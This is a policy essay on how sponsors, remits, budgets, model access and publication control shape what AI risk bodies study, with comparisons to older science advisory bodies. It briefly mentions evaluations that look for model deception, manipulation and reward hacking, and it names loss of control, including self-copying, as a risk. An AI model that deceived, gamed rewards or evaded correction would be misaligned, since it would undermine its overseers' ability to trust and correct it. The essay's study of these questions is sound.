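# Who sets the agenda of AI risk bodies, and how sponsors shape what gets studied

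## What are AI risk bodies, and who can set their agenda?

AI risk bodies are organisations that test AI systems for danger or advise decision-makers on AI risks. Most are only a few years old. The British and American governments announced their state testing institutes in November 2023, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted five more jurisdictions that had followed within the year. Governments, foundations and AI companies pay for these bodies, and whoever pays usually gets some say over which dangers the bodies look for. The same model might help someone culture a pathogen and also mark down job applicants for their surnames, and a team with the skills to test for one of these dangers may not know how to test for the other.

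### Three kinds of body

Government testing institutes are technical teams inside the state. They mainly carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes also do research, help write standards and cooperate with one another. An international network now has ten members, which the AI Security Institute (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British member, the AI Security Institute (hereafter the UK institute), tests leading models before and after release, publishes papers and testing software, and gives grants to outside researchers.

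Officials read this work first, and developers use some of it to fix their safeguards. The public sees only part of it. In November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

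Advisory panels run no tests of their own. Their experts summarise existing research for governments, in reports such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates to 1 July 2026. Companies sometimes read these reports before publication. The reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with about thirty civil society organisations. A panel can summarise only what somebody has already studied, so a risk that the testing bodies neglect will probably get little coverage in the panel's report as well.

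Private and non-profit evaluators test models under testing agreements, which are contracts or memoranda in which a developer grants an outside body access. Four of them (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) agreed to work on OpenAI's premises under the terms of its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Evaluators write first for the developer and, where the agreement allows, for the public. Businesses that buy AI systems would also like evidence from them, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that current evaluations mostly answer developers' questions and serve these buyers poorly.

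### Some terms

A **sponsor** is the minister, department, legislature, foundation or company that funds a body or has authority over it. The UK institute's sponsor is the Cabinet Office, since the prime minister transferred the institute there in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

A **remit** is the written statement of what a body is for and which subjects it may cover. The UK institute's one-sentence mission, published on its government page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing them. That wording rules out very little, so the real choices are made in the **work programme**, the list of projects a body will carry out in a given period. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit Transluce, describes a six-week programme at OpenAI on a single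 subject, which is how well the company's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task).

A **commission** is a sponsor's request that a body study a particular question. In April 2026, for example, Virginia's legislature asked the state's technology and science advisers to study whether licensed private evaluators would be feasible and useful. **Own-initiative power** is a body's right to study a question that no sponsor has asked. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would give licensed evaluators this power by letting each choose which risks to assess.

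People disagree about whether evaluators should have that freedom. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent checking. They would not let evaluators decide which risks warrant regulation, because they fear evaluators would impose their own ideology. The worry is reasonable, but their solution returns the choice to a sponsor, who may also have an ideology.

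### Six places to set an agenda

A sponsor who wants an AI risk body to study one danger and not another can intervene at six points. A single sponsor rarely controls all six.

Legislators and ministers write the **founding remit** for public bodies, and founders and donors write it for private ones. Small differences in wording can change what a body examines. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits on catastrophic risks. In Connecticut's pilot scheme, evaluators test AI systems against whatever standards of risk and harm the state sets. An auditor working in both states could examine the same company's products for quite different things. Ministers can also restate a remit later without a new law. In 2025, one told the UK Parliament that the UK institute's work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

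**Approval of the work programme** usually falls to the directors and parent department of a government institute, or to the chair of a panel and the governments that convened it. A private evaluator negotiates its programme with the developer. Routine documents, such as a scoring guide, can also carry this power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the framework of a test (what counts as harm, which metrics apply, how to analyse results) from authority over its content (the tasks, data and languages used). Its example is a joint exercise on AI agents that the network of government institutes ran in July 2025. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks that mattered in Kenya, but the lead institutes ran those tasks and scored them with their own instruments. The records don't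 show whether Kenya wanted a larger role.

Treasuries and legislatures control the budgets of public bodies, while foundations and developers control those of many private ones. The conditions on the money affect the agenda more than the total does. The clearest example is directed funding, which may be spent only on subjects the funder has chosen. Even a spending announcement can favour one subject. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes another £500 million to be shared among frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, a list that favours cybersecurity however the money is eventually split.

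Some sponsors give evaluators services instead of money. The African research community Masakhane, for example, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models using free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but company credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them.

Ministers commonly choose the heads of public institutes, and boards choose those of private evaluators. Whoever makes the appointment can influence the agenda without giving instructions, by choosing a director who already agrees with them about which risks are serious. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also become security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which puts one person in both the testing body and the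 centre of government. Shared views can also develop without a sponsor's involvement. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that many evaluators share social circles and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk with company staff.

Developers control **access to models**, including for most government institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outside access still depends in practice on the developer's discretion, and is often black-box access, in which the tester sends a model inputs and reads its outputs. This isn't enough to answer some questions. Finding out how training produced a behaviour requires training details, and examining a model's internal workings requires the model itself. Timing also limits the agenda. None of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues reviewed documents any access before release,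 so their evidence came too late to inform the decision to release.

Companies can also give less access than they promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to demand access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, draft rules from 2026 would extend that power to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to every level of access that a company's own employees have.

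A government department generally controls its own institute's **permission to publish**, and a developer can gain the same control over a private evaluator by contract. This power restricts which findings are released, but it also affects the agenda, because a team that expects to be barred from publishing on a subject has less reason to spend its limited time studying it.

Different parties control these points, so a body can be free of one sponsor and still depend on another. A state institute with public money and a broad remit will struggle to study a model that its developer declines to share. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Where African teams designed the test but outsiders controlled the computing power, funding or model access, no team's independence rated above "partial". Only two projects rated high, and their teams controlled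 both the test design and those resources. The sample is small, and the result is partly built in, because the study's definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, the finding is a good reason to look beyond a body's founding document when asking who sets its agenda.

### The main families of risk

Seven families cover most of what AI risk bodies study or might study.

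| Family | The harm | A question a body could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | People use AI to build weapons or break into computers | How much does a model help an unskilled attacker? |
| Loss of control | AI systems act against their operators' wishes and evade correction | Can a model copy itself to another machine? |
| Bias and discrimination | AI systems treat some groups worse than others | Does a hiring tool rank equal candidates differently by sex? |
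| Misinformation and persuasion | AI spreads falsehoods or manipulates opinion | How far does a chatbot shift a voter's views? |
| Effects on work | Jobs disappear or get worse | Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people? |
| Harm to users | People come to harm through using a product themselves | Does a chatbot give dangerous medical advice? |
| Concentration of power | A few firms or officials gain power that nobody can check | Could a leader use AI to replace staff who might refuse orders? |

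The families overlap. Kenya's phishing tasks, for example, concern criminal misuse, but the victims are ordinary people. The families also call for different methods. A machine-learning team can test a model's hacking ability in a laboratory, but effects on work show up in hiring records, and concentration of power hardly shows up in model tests. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Weidinger and others, which found that evaluations mostly measured what text models can do and neglected their effects on people and institutions. Some of that imbalance may come from what is easy to measure rather than from sponsors' wishes.

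Legislation shows the imbalance too. Of the eight American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues tabulate, the three that provide for regular checks of frontier developers or their models all focus on catastrophic risk. A draft that Anthropic put to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would exclude a biased hiring tool. Kalkar and colleagues object that this puts a developer's agenda ahead of more common harms. They work at evaluation organisations and might gain from a wider market, but their reading of the bills is fair. Supporters of such a threshold can argue that drastic government powers should be kept for drastic cases, and that other laws can deal with discrimination.

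### Altered findings and chosen questions

A sponsor might change what researchers conclude or choose what they look for, and people often confuse the two. The better-known worry is about conclusions. Across many fields, industry-funded studies tend to favour the funder, even when their methods are as good as those of other studies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* calls this the "funding effect" and suggests that it arises partly because sponsors suppress unwelcome studies and partly because of design choices that suit the sponsor.

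Sponsors can set a research agenda without distorting any of the findings. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if every exercise study were sound, together they would still direct attention away from the sponsors' products. The percentages do not prove that the companies steered researchers, since those who applied for the money may already have been working on exercise.

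The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons, finds that it gives little help, and reports this accurately. The report would be correct, but readers would learn nothing about whether the model discriminates. Replication and open data, the usual defences against distorted results, would not help.

A single contract can distort both what evaluators report and what they investigate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work may soften their findings, and that overly restrictive terms could stop them from following up something unexpected. Readers can at least dispute a softened finding, but if the terms prevent the follow-up, there is no finding to dispute.

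## How can choosing the questions shape what is known?

Political scientists were debating this kind of control in the early 1960s, when many studies of power in American communities looked only at decisions people had made. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that this approach misses disputes that never start. They described "nondecision-making", in which people limit decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures.

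Their example was Springdale, a small town that two sociologists studied in the 1950s. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. So they never raised their complaints, and a researcher who read only the record of town decisions would have found no dispute about the schools.

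One objection to Bachrach and Baratz was that nobody can study something that didn't happen. They replied that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the arrangements that keep it quiet. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) makes a better objection, that their term fails to separate covert control by particular people from a general tilt in a community's habits and values. This objection is fair, and it matters for AI risk bodies. An evaluator might ignore AI's effects on work because its funder would refuse to pay for the research, or because it hired only machine-learning engineers and nobody thought of the subject. Its list of projects would look the same either way. A change of funder would remove the fear of refusal but wouldn't affect the hiring.

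Bachrach and Baratz also defined "power" narrowly. One party has power over another only if the two want different things and the weaker one gives way for fear of losing something it values more. If the weaker party gives way because the other's reasons make sense by the weaker party's own values, Bachrach and Baratz call this authority. By that definition, a sponsor who convinces a testing team to drop a subject hasn't used power. Experts can also convince sponsors, so influence over the agenda can run both ways. In practice, power and authority are hard to tell apart, since a team that was persuaded and a team that feared for its budget may both say they agreed.

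### Sponsors and the experts they pay

Principal-agent theory, which political science borrowed from economics, starts with the problems a sponsor faces. A principal has money or authority but lacks the skill for a task, so it delegates the task to an agent who has that skill. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, applied this to research funding, with the government as principal and scientists as agents. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does, which makes control hard. Guston quotes the geologist John Wesley Powell, who told a congressional commission in 1884 that researchers had to keep modifying their work, so the law could not directly control it.

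In the theory, two problems follow. In **adverse selection**, the sponsor can't tell which applicant is right for the job. In **moral hazard**, the chosen agent may spend the money on something else, and the sponsor may not notice. Guston's example of moral hazard is "bootstrapping", where researchers hold back funds from one project to spend on another, usually a more exploratory one. Sponsors can respond by demanding reports, making agents compete, or giving them a share of the gains.

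The principal-agent worry is nearly the reverse of Bachrach and Baratz's. Suppose a minister funds a testing team to study cybersecurity, and the team quietly spends some of the money studying discrimination. In principal-agent terms, the team is shirking. Someone worried about nondecisions might say it has rescued a neglected question. Neither label is enough to show that the team was right, because the minister answers to voters and the team doesn't, but the team may understand the danger better.

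The team may also have interests of its own. Guston draws on the economist William Niskanen, who argued that government bureaus use their better information to win larger budgets than well-informed legislators would choose. The staff of an AI institute face the same temptation, since an alarming new risk helps justify hiring more people. Other scholars think that legislators have enough tools, including budgets, appointments and oversight, to control agencies. Guston sides with neither view and treats the relationship as a "two-way street".

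Research funding often involves more than two parties. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes Braun's three-sided version of the theory, in which a funding council stands between politicians and scientists and depends on both. Scientists' interests dominated these councils after the Second World War, but by 2003 Braun and Guston thought political interests were increasingly capturing them. Many government AI institutes are in a similar position, between the department that funds them and the developers who supply the models. Braun and Guston add that principals can also shirk, by not delivering what they promised. For example, a developer might give an institute narrower access to a model than it had announced.

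Accounts differ on how much control sponsors get this way. Braun and Guston describe a small study by Caswill, which found that funders rarely monitored research contracts and that scientists rarely abused their freedom. One reason Caswill gives is that scientists want to be sure of future money. That motive might also lead them to avoid proposing anything the funder would dislike. Shove, in *Principals, agents and research programmes*, is more sceptical that funders steer research much. Shove found that researchers moved between several funders' programmes and used them for their own ends, with collective results that principal-agent theory could not capture. Braun and Guston answer that a sponsor should expect this when its agents cooperate instead of competing.

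### Proposing only what the sponsor will approve

The Springdale administrators practised what can be called **anticipation**, leaving a project out of a proposal because they expected the sponsor to refuse it. Simple arithmetic shows when an AI risk body would do the same.

Suppose the body is drafting next year's work programme. It values a broad programme covering cyberattacks and discrimination at 10, a narrow one covering only cyberattacks at 7, and no programme at 0. The sponsor will certainly approve the narrow programme but will refuse the broad one with probability *p*.

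If refusal leaves the body with nothing, the broad proposal is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance of refusal. This is more than the narrow programme's 7 only when *p* is below 0.3. A body that puts the chance of refusal at 40% will therefore propose the narrow programme, even though it prefers the broad one and thinks the sponsor would probably accept it.

Now suppose the body may resubmit after a refusal, and a programme that starts late is worth 5. The broad proposal is then worth 10(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 10 − 5*p*, which is more than 7 whenever *p* is below 0.6. The body now proposes the broad programme, even though the sponsor and the 40% chance of refusal are the same.

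An outsider who counted refusals would get this backwards. Under the harsh rule the sponsor never refuses anything, because the body never proposes anything risky. Under the gentler rule the sponsor turns down about four broad proposals in ten. A record without refusals therefore does not show independence, and a few more refusals after a change of rules might be good news. (A reserved budget, which the body could spend without approval, would remove the gamble for part of the programme.)

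A record of agreement doesn't prove that the sponsor is in control either. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich to point out that the side that seems to be in control may be adapting to what it expects the other to accept. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will see them all pass, but that is hardly evidence of power over Congress. Similarly, a sponsor might commission only the studies that a body already wanted to do.

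The probability *p* is also only the body's guess. Bachrach and Baratz mention people who grudgingly conform to what they think someone else wants, then discover that they misread that person. A body that wrongly expects refusal may never discover its mistake, because it never sends the proposal that would reveal it. An informal conversation could help. If the body's experts can also persuade the sponsor enough to bring *p* down from 0.4 to 0.2, the broad programme becomes worth proposing even under the harsh rule.

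The values of 10 and 7 are also the body's own, and the sponsor may have good reasons to disagree with them. It might have secret intelligence about an attack, or know that another agency is already studying discrimination. In either case, the narrow programme could be the better use of public money. The example shows how a body can hide its preferences from the record, but not that those preferences were wise.

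Some researchers do avoid work that could get them into trouble. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes interviews that co-author Joanna Kempner and others held with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities. Formal rules explained only part of what these researchers avoided. More often, they had learned an unwritten limit by watching a colleague get into trouble, which became a "cautionary tale". One researcher worked with mice and fruit flies but not with primates, for fear of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but thought the idea was politically taboo.

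These interviews are good evidence that researchers censor themselves but weak evidence about sponsors, because much of the pressure they describe came from activists and public opinion. The interviewers also chose which fields to cover in order to find a range of experiences, so we can't use the interviews to estimate how common each experience is.

### How an untested risk comes to look absent

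Even without any fear of refusal, how a body divides its tests affects which dangers it will find. If a model fails in a particular way in 2% of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that testers see at least one failure is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of trials | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 55 | 67% |
| 100 | 87% |

Suppose a body can run 110 trials on a model that has a security failure and a discrimination failure, each of which appears in 2% of the relevant trials. If the body runs 100 trials on security and 10 on discrimination, it has a 71% chance of finding the security failure and missing the discrimination one. The chance of the opposite result is about 2%. A report of the first result would be accurate, but most readers would conclude that the model had a security problem and treated people fairly.

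An even split would give the body a 67% chance of finding each failure, but that isn't automatically better. If the security failure could shut down a hospital, it might deserve most of the trials. The body should then say that it hardly looked for discrimination and explain how little ten clean trials prove. A model that failed 26% of the time would still pass ten trials in a row about once in every twenty attempts. If the body ran no trials, it could not rule out any failure rate.

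Real testing is often harder than the formula suggests, because the formula holds only if the trials are independent and testers recognise a failure when they see one. A biased hiring tool may give answers that each look reasonable, and the bias may appear only when someone compares its answers for many similar applicants. A team that reads the answers one at a time could run thousands of trials without detecting the bias.

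*Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) helps explain why readers mistake a lack of research on a risk for evidence of safety. Skilled technical work looks complete as well as rigorous, so people assume that the analysts have considered every risk. Jasanoff gives the example of toxicologists, who kept refining their methods while wrongly assuming that people encounter one chemical at a time, and who tended to ignore mixtures as too messy to analyse. Regulators noticed how little they knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals only after accidents had exposed people to them, because they hadn't seen a need for the information before. A neglected risk can stay neglected because, without findings, nobody has a reason to pay for the tests that might produce some.

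The damage also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Frickel and colleagues describe a long dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. American and Canadian regulators restricted individual chemicals when science showed that they were harmful, so untested chemicals stayed on the market. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, wanted to treat the whole class as dangerous and make industry show which uses were safe and essential. These critics argued that testing chemicals one by one could never be systematic, because there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands to check.

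If a company may release an AI model unless testers find a danger, every danger the testers don't test for counts in favour of release, but if the company must first show that the model is safe in some respect, a missing test counts against release.

### Who can say that a question is missing?

Frickel and colleagues use the term **undone science** for research that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored, although social movements or other civil society groups think it worth doing. They argue that knowledge tends to follow the interests of privileged groups, because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders. They stress that this is only a tendency and that its strength would have to be measured. Funders differ, elites disagree, scientists have some autonomy, and a few projects need no outside money.

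The definition relies on somebody noticing the gap, and the people affected may not agree that there is one. At a British breast cancer charity, Sahra Gibbon found that very few of the women involved wanted to influence its research priorities. A marginal group of advocates saw research into environmental causes as undone science, but most others didn't see it as a priority. Movements can also stop research, as the animal rights cases show. A campaign group's complaint that an AI institute ignores some harm is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to decide what the institute should study.

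*The neglected heart of science policy* (Sarewitz and Pielke, 2007) proposes comparing the supply of knowledge with the demand for it, and asking whether one set of research projects would serve a social goal better than another. For an AI risk body, this would mean asking which decisions its tests could change, as well as which tests its staff know how to run.

Science advisers face a related choice about how far to go beyond the question they were given. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke distinguishes several roles. A "science arbiter" answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the options, often to one, and a "stealth" advocate does this while posing as neutral. An "honest broker" clarifies the options or adds to them. A body that works only on commissions can be an excellent science arbiter while its sponsor chooses every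 question. To act as an honest broker, it would probably need some power to start studies on its own initiative.

Pielke wants committees with close ties to policymakers to do most of this arbitration and brokering. Such ties would make the advice more useful, but they would also show committee members what policymakers don't want to hear.

In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a 2008 review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, Jasanoff disagrees with Pielke and argues that values already affect research priorities and methods, often without public debate. If so, an adviser who lays out every option at the end can't make up for questions that nobody studied at the start. Jasanoff also denies that more options are always better. In Britain, the 1984 Warnock report on embryo research helped calm a bitter dispute by setting a limit of 14 days, after which researchers may not experiment on an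 embryo.

Jasanoff's remedy is democratic accountability, including expert committees with balanced and fair representation. This complicates the case for independence, because a body independent of its sponsor will still choose its questions according to somebody's values, and the people who live with the results have a claim to contest that choice too.

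## How do established science advisory bodies get their questions?

Older advisory bodies have divided the choice of questions between experts and sponsors in very different ways. The table compares five of them based on their founding laws and procedures.

| Body | Who proposes a question | Who approves it | May it act unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (UK) | Ministers or the council | The council, which must also consider whatever ministers refer to it | Yes, by law |
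| National Academies (US) | Usually a sponsor | The sponsor and the Academies' governing board | Yes, if they pay for the study themselves |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US, closed 1995) | Committee chairs in Congress, the office's board or its director | The board, made up of members of Congress | Partly: its director could start a study after consulting the board |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Governments and observer organisations | Member governments, by consensus | No |
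| European Food Safety Authority | EU institutions, member states or the authority | The authority, though it must answer the European Commission | Yes, by law |

### A drugs council with two lists

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises British ministers on controlling drugs and reducing the harm they do. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* requires it to consider any drugs question that ministers refer to it. The council must also keep drug misuse under review and advise ministers whenever it thinks this "expedient", whether or not they have asked. Ministers must consult the council before asking Parliament to change the list of controlled drugs, though they can reject its advice.

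They also choose its members. Under the Act's first schedule, the Home Secretary appoints the chair and at least twenty members.

In October 2009 the UK Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the psychopharmacologist David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs over what Research Professional News describes as disagreements on government policy. Ministers had recently moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice. Nutt criticised the decision in a lecture and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Johnson replied that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several council members resigned in protest.

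The quarrel was about what the council's chair could say in public after the work on cannabis was done, not about whether the council could study the drug. The *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, which ministers issued in 2010, mostly dealt with that problem. The version annexed to the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) leaves advisers free to publish their research and to explain advice that contradicts policy. Ministers should not prejudge advice or reject it before publication. Both sides must avoid undermining "mutual trust", a phrase that a minister could still use against an outspoken chair. The principles promise freedom from political interference in general terms, but none of them specifies who chooses the subjects that advisers study.

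The Home Office's *Working Protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council*, agreed in November 2011, sets out how the council gets its questions. Ministers send the council their priorities in writing, and the council uses these to draw up a three-year work programme, which can also include subjects it chooses itself. Before ministers commission anything more, they should take account of the work already under way, including the council's own projects. If the council can't do the work in the order ministers want, its chair explains why. Ministers can't veto the council's own projects, but the council can only pursue them "within available resources". When the council needs new research to assess a drug, it can recommend the research but does not control the budget for it.

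Recent programmes suggest that the council uses its freedom to choose some of its own topics. In a June 2025 letter, the Home Office's *ACMD 3-year work programme 2025 to 2028* (2025), the policing minister, Diana Johnson, asked for work on crime by drug users, drug use among women and girls, and medicinal cannabis. She also endorsed the subjects that the council had picked for itself that year. *ACMD work programme 2026*, by the council's next chair, David Wood (2026), lists four government commissions and eight self-commissioned projects. One of the eight is about safer pipes for inhaling drugs, which the 1971 Act does not allow anyone to supply. The number of projects is a poor measure of effort, and some of the council's own projects are technical updates on new substances.

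The wording of a commission can also influence the answer. In an earlier report, the council had suggested public health responses for police and courts to consider when dealing with drug users who commit crimes. Building on that report, Johnson asked how far dependent users could be deterred from reoffending, and how the criminal justice system might best deter them. Johnson also asked about compulsory treatment, but an expert who answers the deterrence question has already accepted much of the minister's view of the problem.

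Most British scientific committees have less protection than the drugs council, whose right to advise unasked is in an Act of Parliament that a minister can't rewrite by letter. Under the UK government's code, committees should help set their own agenda, publish their future work programmes, and settle programmes and priorities with their department's chief scientific adviser. The code leaves most departments to write their committees' terms of reference. It is guidance, so a department can ignore it without breaking the law. Under the Hazardous Substances Advisory Committee's *Code of Practice*, the lead minister sets the terms of reference and agrees the strategic work plans.

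### A task agreed with the sponsor

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private non-profit institutions that advise the American government under an 1863 charter. Their studies usually begin with a sponsor, often a federal agency. Before anyone signs a contract, Academies staff and board members work with the sponsor to write a "statement of task", which sets the study's questions and limits. The National Academies' *Program Sponsors* explains that the executive committee of their governing board must also approve the plan. This review often changes the task and occasionally ends the project, according to an account published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016). Sponsors may nominate experts for the study committee, but the president of the National Academy of Sciences makes the final decision, and the committee then works independently of the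 sponsor.

That independence applies much more to the answers than to the questions. Under the National Academies' current rules, *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, reviewers check that a report addresses its statement of task "without exceeding it". Every sponsor must agree to a substantial change to a project, so a committee that finds a worse danger halfway through can't simply switch to it. Federally sponsored work is also expected to follow "changing federal priorities". There is a good reason to tie studies to sponsors, because advice that no decision-maker wants may have little effect, but doing so gives sponsors a great deal of influence over what gets studied.

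A sponsor can also stop a study it has agreed to fund. In August 2016 the Interior Department's surface-mining office agreed to pay the Academies $1,003,553 to study health risks near surface coal mines in Central Appalachia. West Virginia officials had asked for the work after scientists described higher risks of cancer and birth defects near the mines, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Admin. Halts Mountaintop Mining Health Risks Study by National Academies*. A year later, under a new president, the department ordered the Academies to stop. The National Academies (2017) held the public meetings already scheduled in Kentucky and offered to resume the study as soon as the department allowed, but the study never resumed.

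The department changed its explanation for stopping the study. Its letter said that it was reviewing all grants above $100,000, largely because of its budget. A spokesperson later called the study "duplicative" and said that it took money from more important work, such as securing public lands along the Mexican border. Volcovici (2018) reported in *U.S. Interior Department axed health study on coal without clear reason* that the department could not show its inspector general any evidence of a formal review, or any specific criteria for deciding which grants to stop.

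The budget explanation looks weakest. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Costs Claimed under NAS Cooperative Agreement with OSMRE* (2018) reports that the money came from an expired appropriation. So the department could not spend the remaining $548,443 on the border or any other new purpose, and had to return it to the Treasury. It had already paid $455,110 for a study that produced no report.

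It is less clear who wanted the study stopped. Volcovici cites public records, obtained by the magazine Pacific Standard, showing that a senior Interior official pushed for a suspension after meeting coal industry groups. But documents a campaign group later obtained did not identify who gave the order, according to PEER's *Identity of Who Ordered Halt on Mountain-Top Mining Study Still a Mystery* (2019), and the department withheld others. The records support a suspicion of industry influence but don't prove it.

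The Academies can act without a sponsor if they have their own money. In August 2025, after the EPA announced that it would rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the Academies began an evidence review that nobody in government had commissioned. *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025) announced that the National Academy of Sciences would fund it. Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called the review a departure from the usual practice of answering government requests. According to *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025), the money came from two endowments, and the committee published its report in September, a few days before the EPA's deadline for public comments.

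The Academies drew complaints about the study even though they paid for it. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, called the decision to review the EPA's proposal "a blatant partisan act" and objected to the use of private donors' money. In May 2026, Zhang (2026) reported that the White House was interested in whether the Academies should lose access to federal funds. Eleven Republican representatives had complained about the Academies' work, particularly a chapter on climate science in a reference manual on scientific evidence. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in July, days after the Academies updated a report on climate change and extreme weather, President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring them from federal funding.

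The self-funded study can't explain all of the Academies' financial trouble. Mervis (2025) describes a restructuring, after a loss of federal money, that could close up to a fifth of their advisory boards. Zhang (2026) notes in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* that the Academies' spending on federally sponsored studies fell in 2025, while the administration was cancelling science grants more widely. Even so, the threats of 2026 followed particular climate work, and anyone at the Academies planning another such study will know that.

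### A board of legislators

The Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for the US Congress. Its founders tried to prevent political capture by sharing control equally between the parties. Under the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, three Democrats and three Republicans from each chamber sat on its board. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start a study, as could the director in consultation with the board.

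This made it hard for either party to use the office against the other, but the board didn't control the office's budget. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, their leaders promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was an easy target at roughly $22 million a year. Critics also thought it worked too slowly and that Congress could get similar advice elsewhere. Amo Houghton, a Republican member of the board, persuaded the House to vote to keep a smaller version, but the final budget left it out. The office closed in September 1995.

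The new majority's search for visible savings is enough to explain why Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Some of the office's defenders suspected revenge for its 1980s studies, which had cast doubt on President Reagan's plans for missile defence, but this is a weak explanation because the best-known of those studies were about ten years old by then. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the office, so its remit still exists in law, though nobody carries it out. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a team that does some similar work.

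### Governments that approve the outline

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess published research on the climate. The governments that sponsor it are also its members, a design that some AI panels have partly copied.

A report starts with a scoping meeting. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's elected bureau, made up mostly of scientists, selects the participants. They draft an outline with chapter titles and short lists of topics. Governments then debate the outline, can change it, and must approve it by consensus before the authors start work. The authors may treat the topic lists as a guide, which gives them some freedom within each chapter.

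Years after approving the outline, governments meet again to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the much longer full report without negotiating its text. The second meeting gets more public attention, but the first has more influence on which questions get studied. In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed charts from a summary because they objected to how the charts grouped countries' emissions by income. The analysis stayed in the full report. But when governments cut a subject from the outline, the full report may not cover it at all.

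Governments had this earlier kind of dispute in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. They agreed on outlines for the three main volumes of the next assessment, but not for a separate report on how countries should count the carbon dioxide they capture or remove. Much of the argument was about whether the report should cover removing carbon dioxide from seawater. Countries investing in such methods need an agreed way to count the results. Some delegations thought the methods were too immature, and worried that official counting rules would encourage their use before anyone understood the effects on the sea. The governments postponed the decision to a later session.

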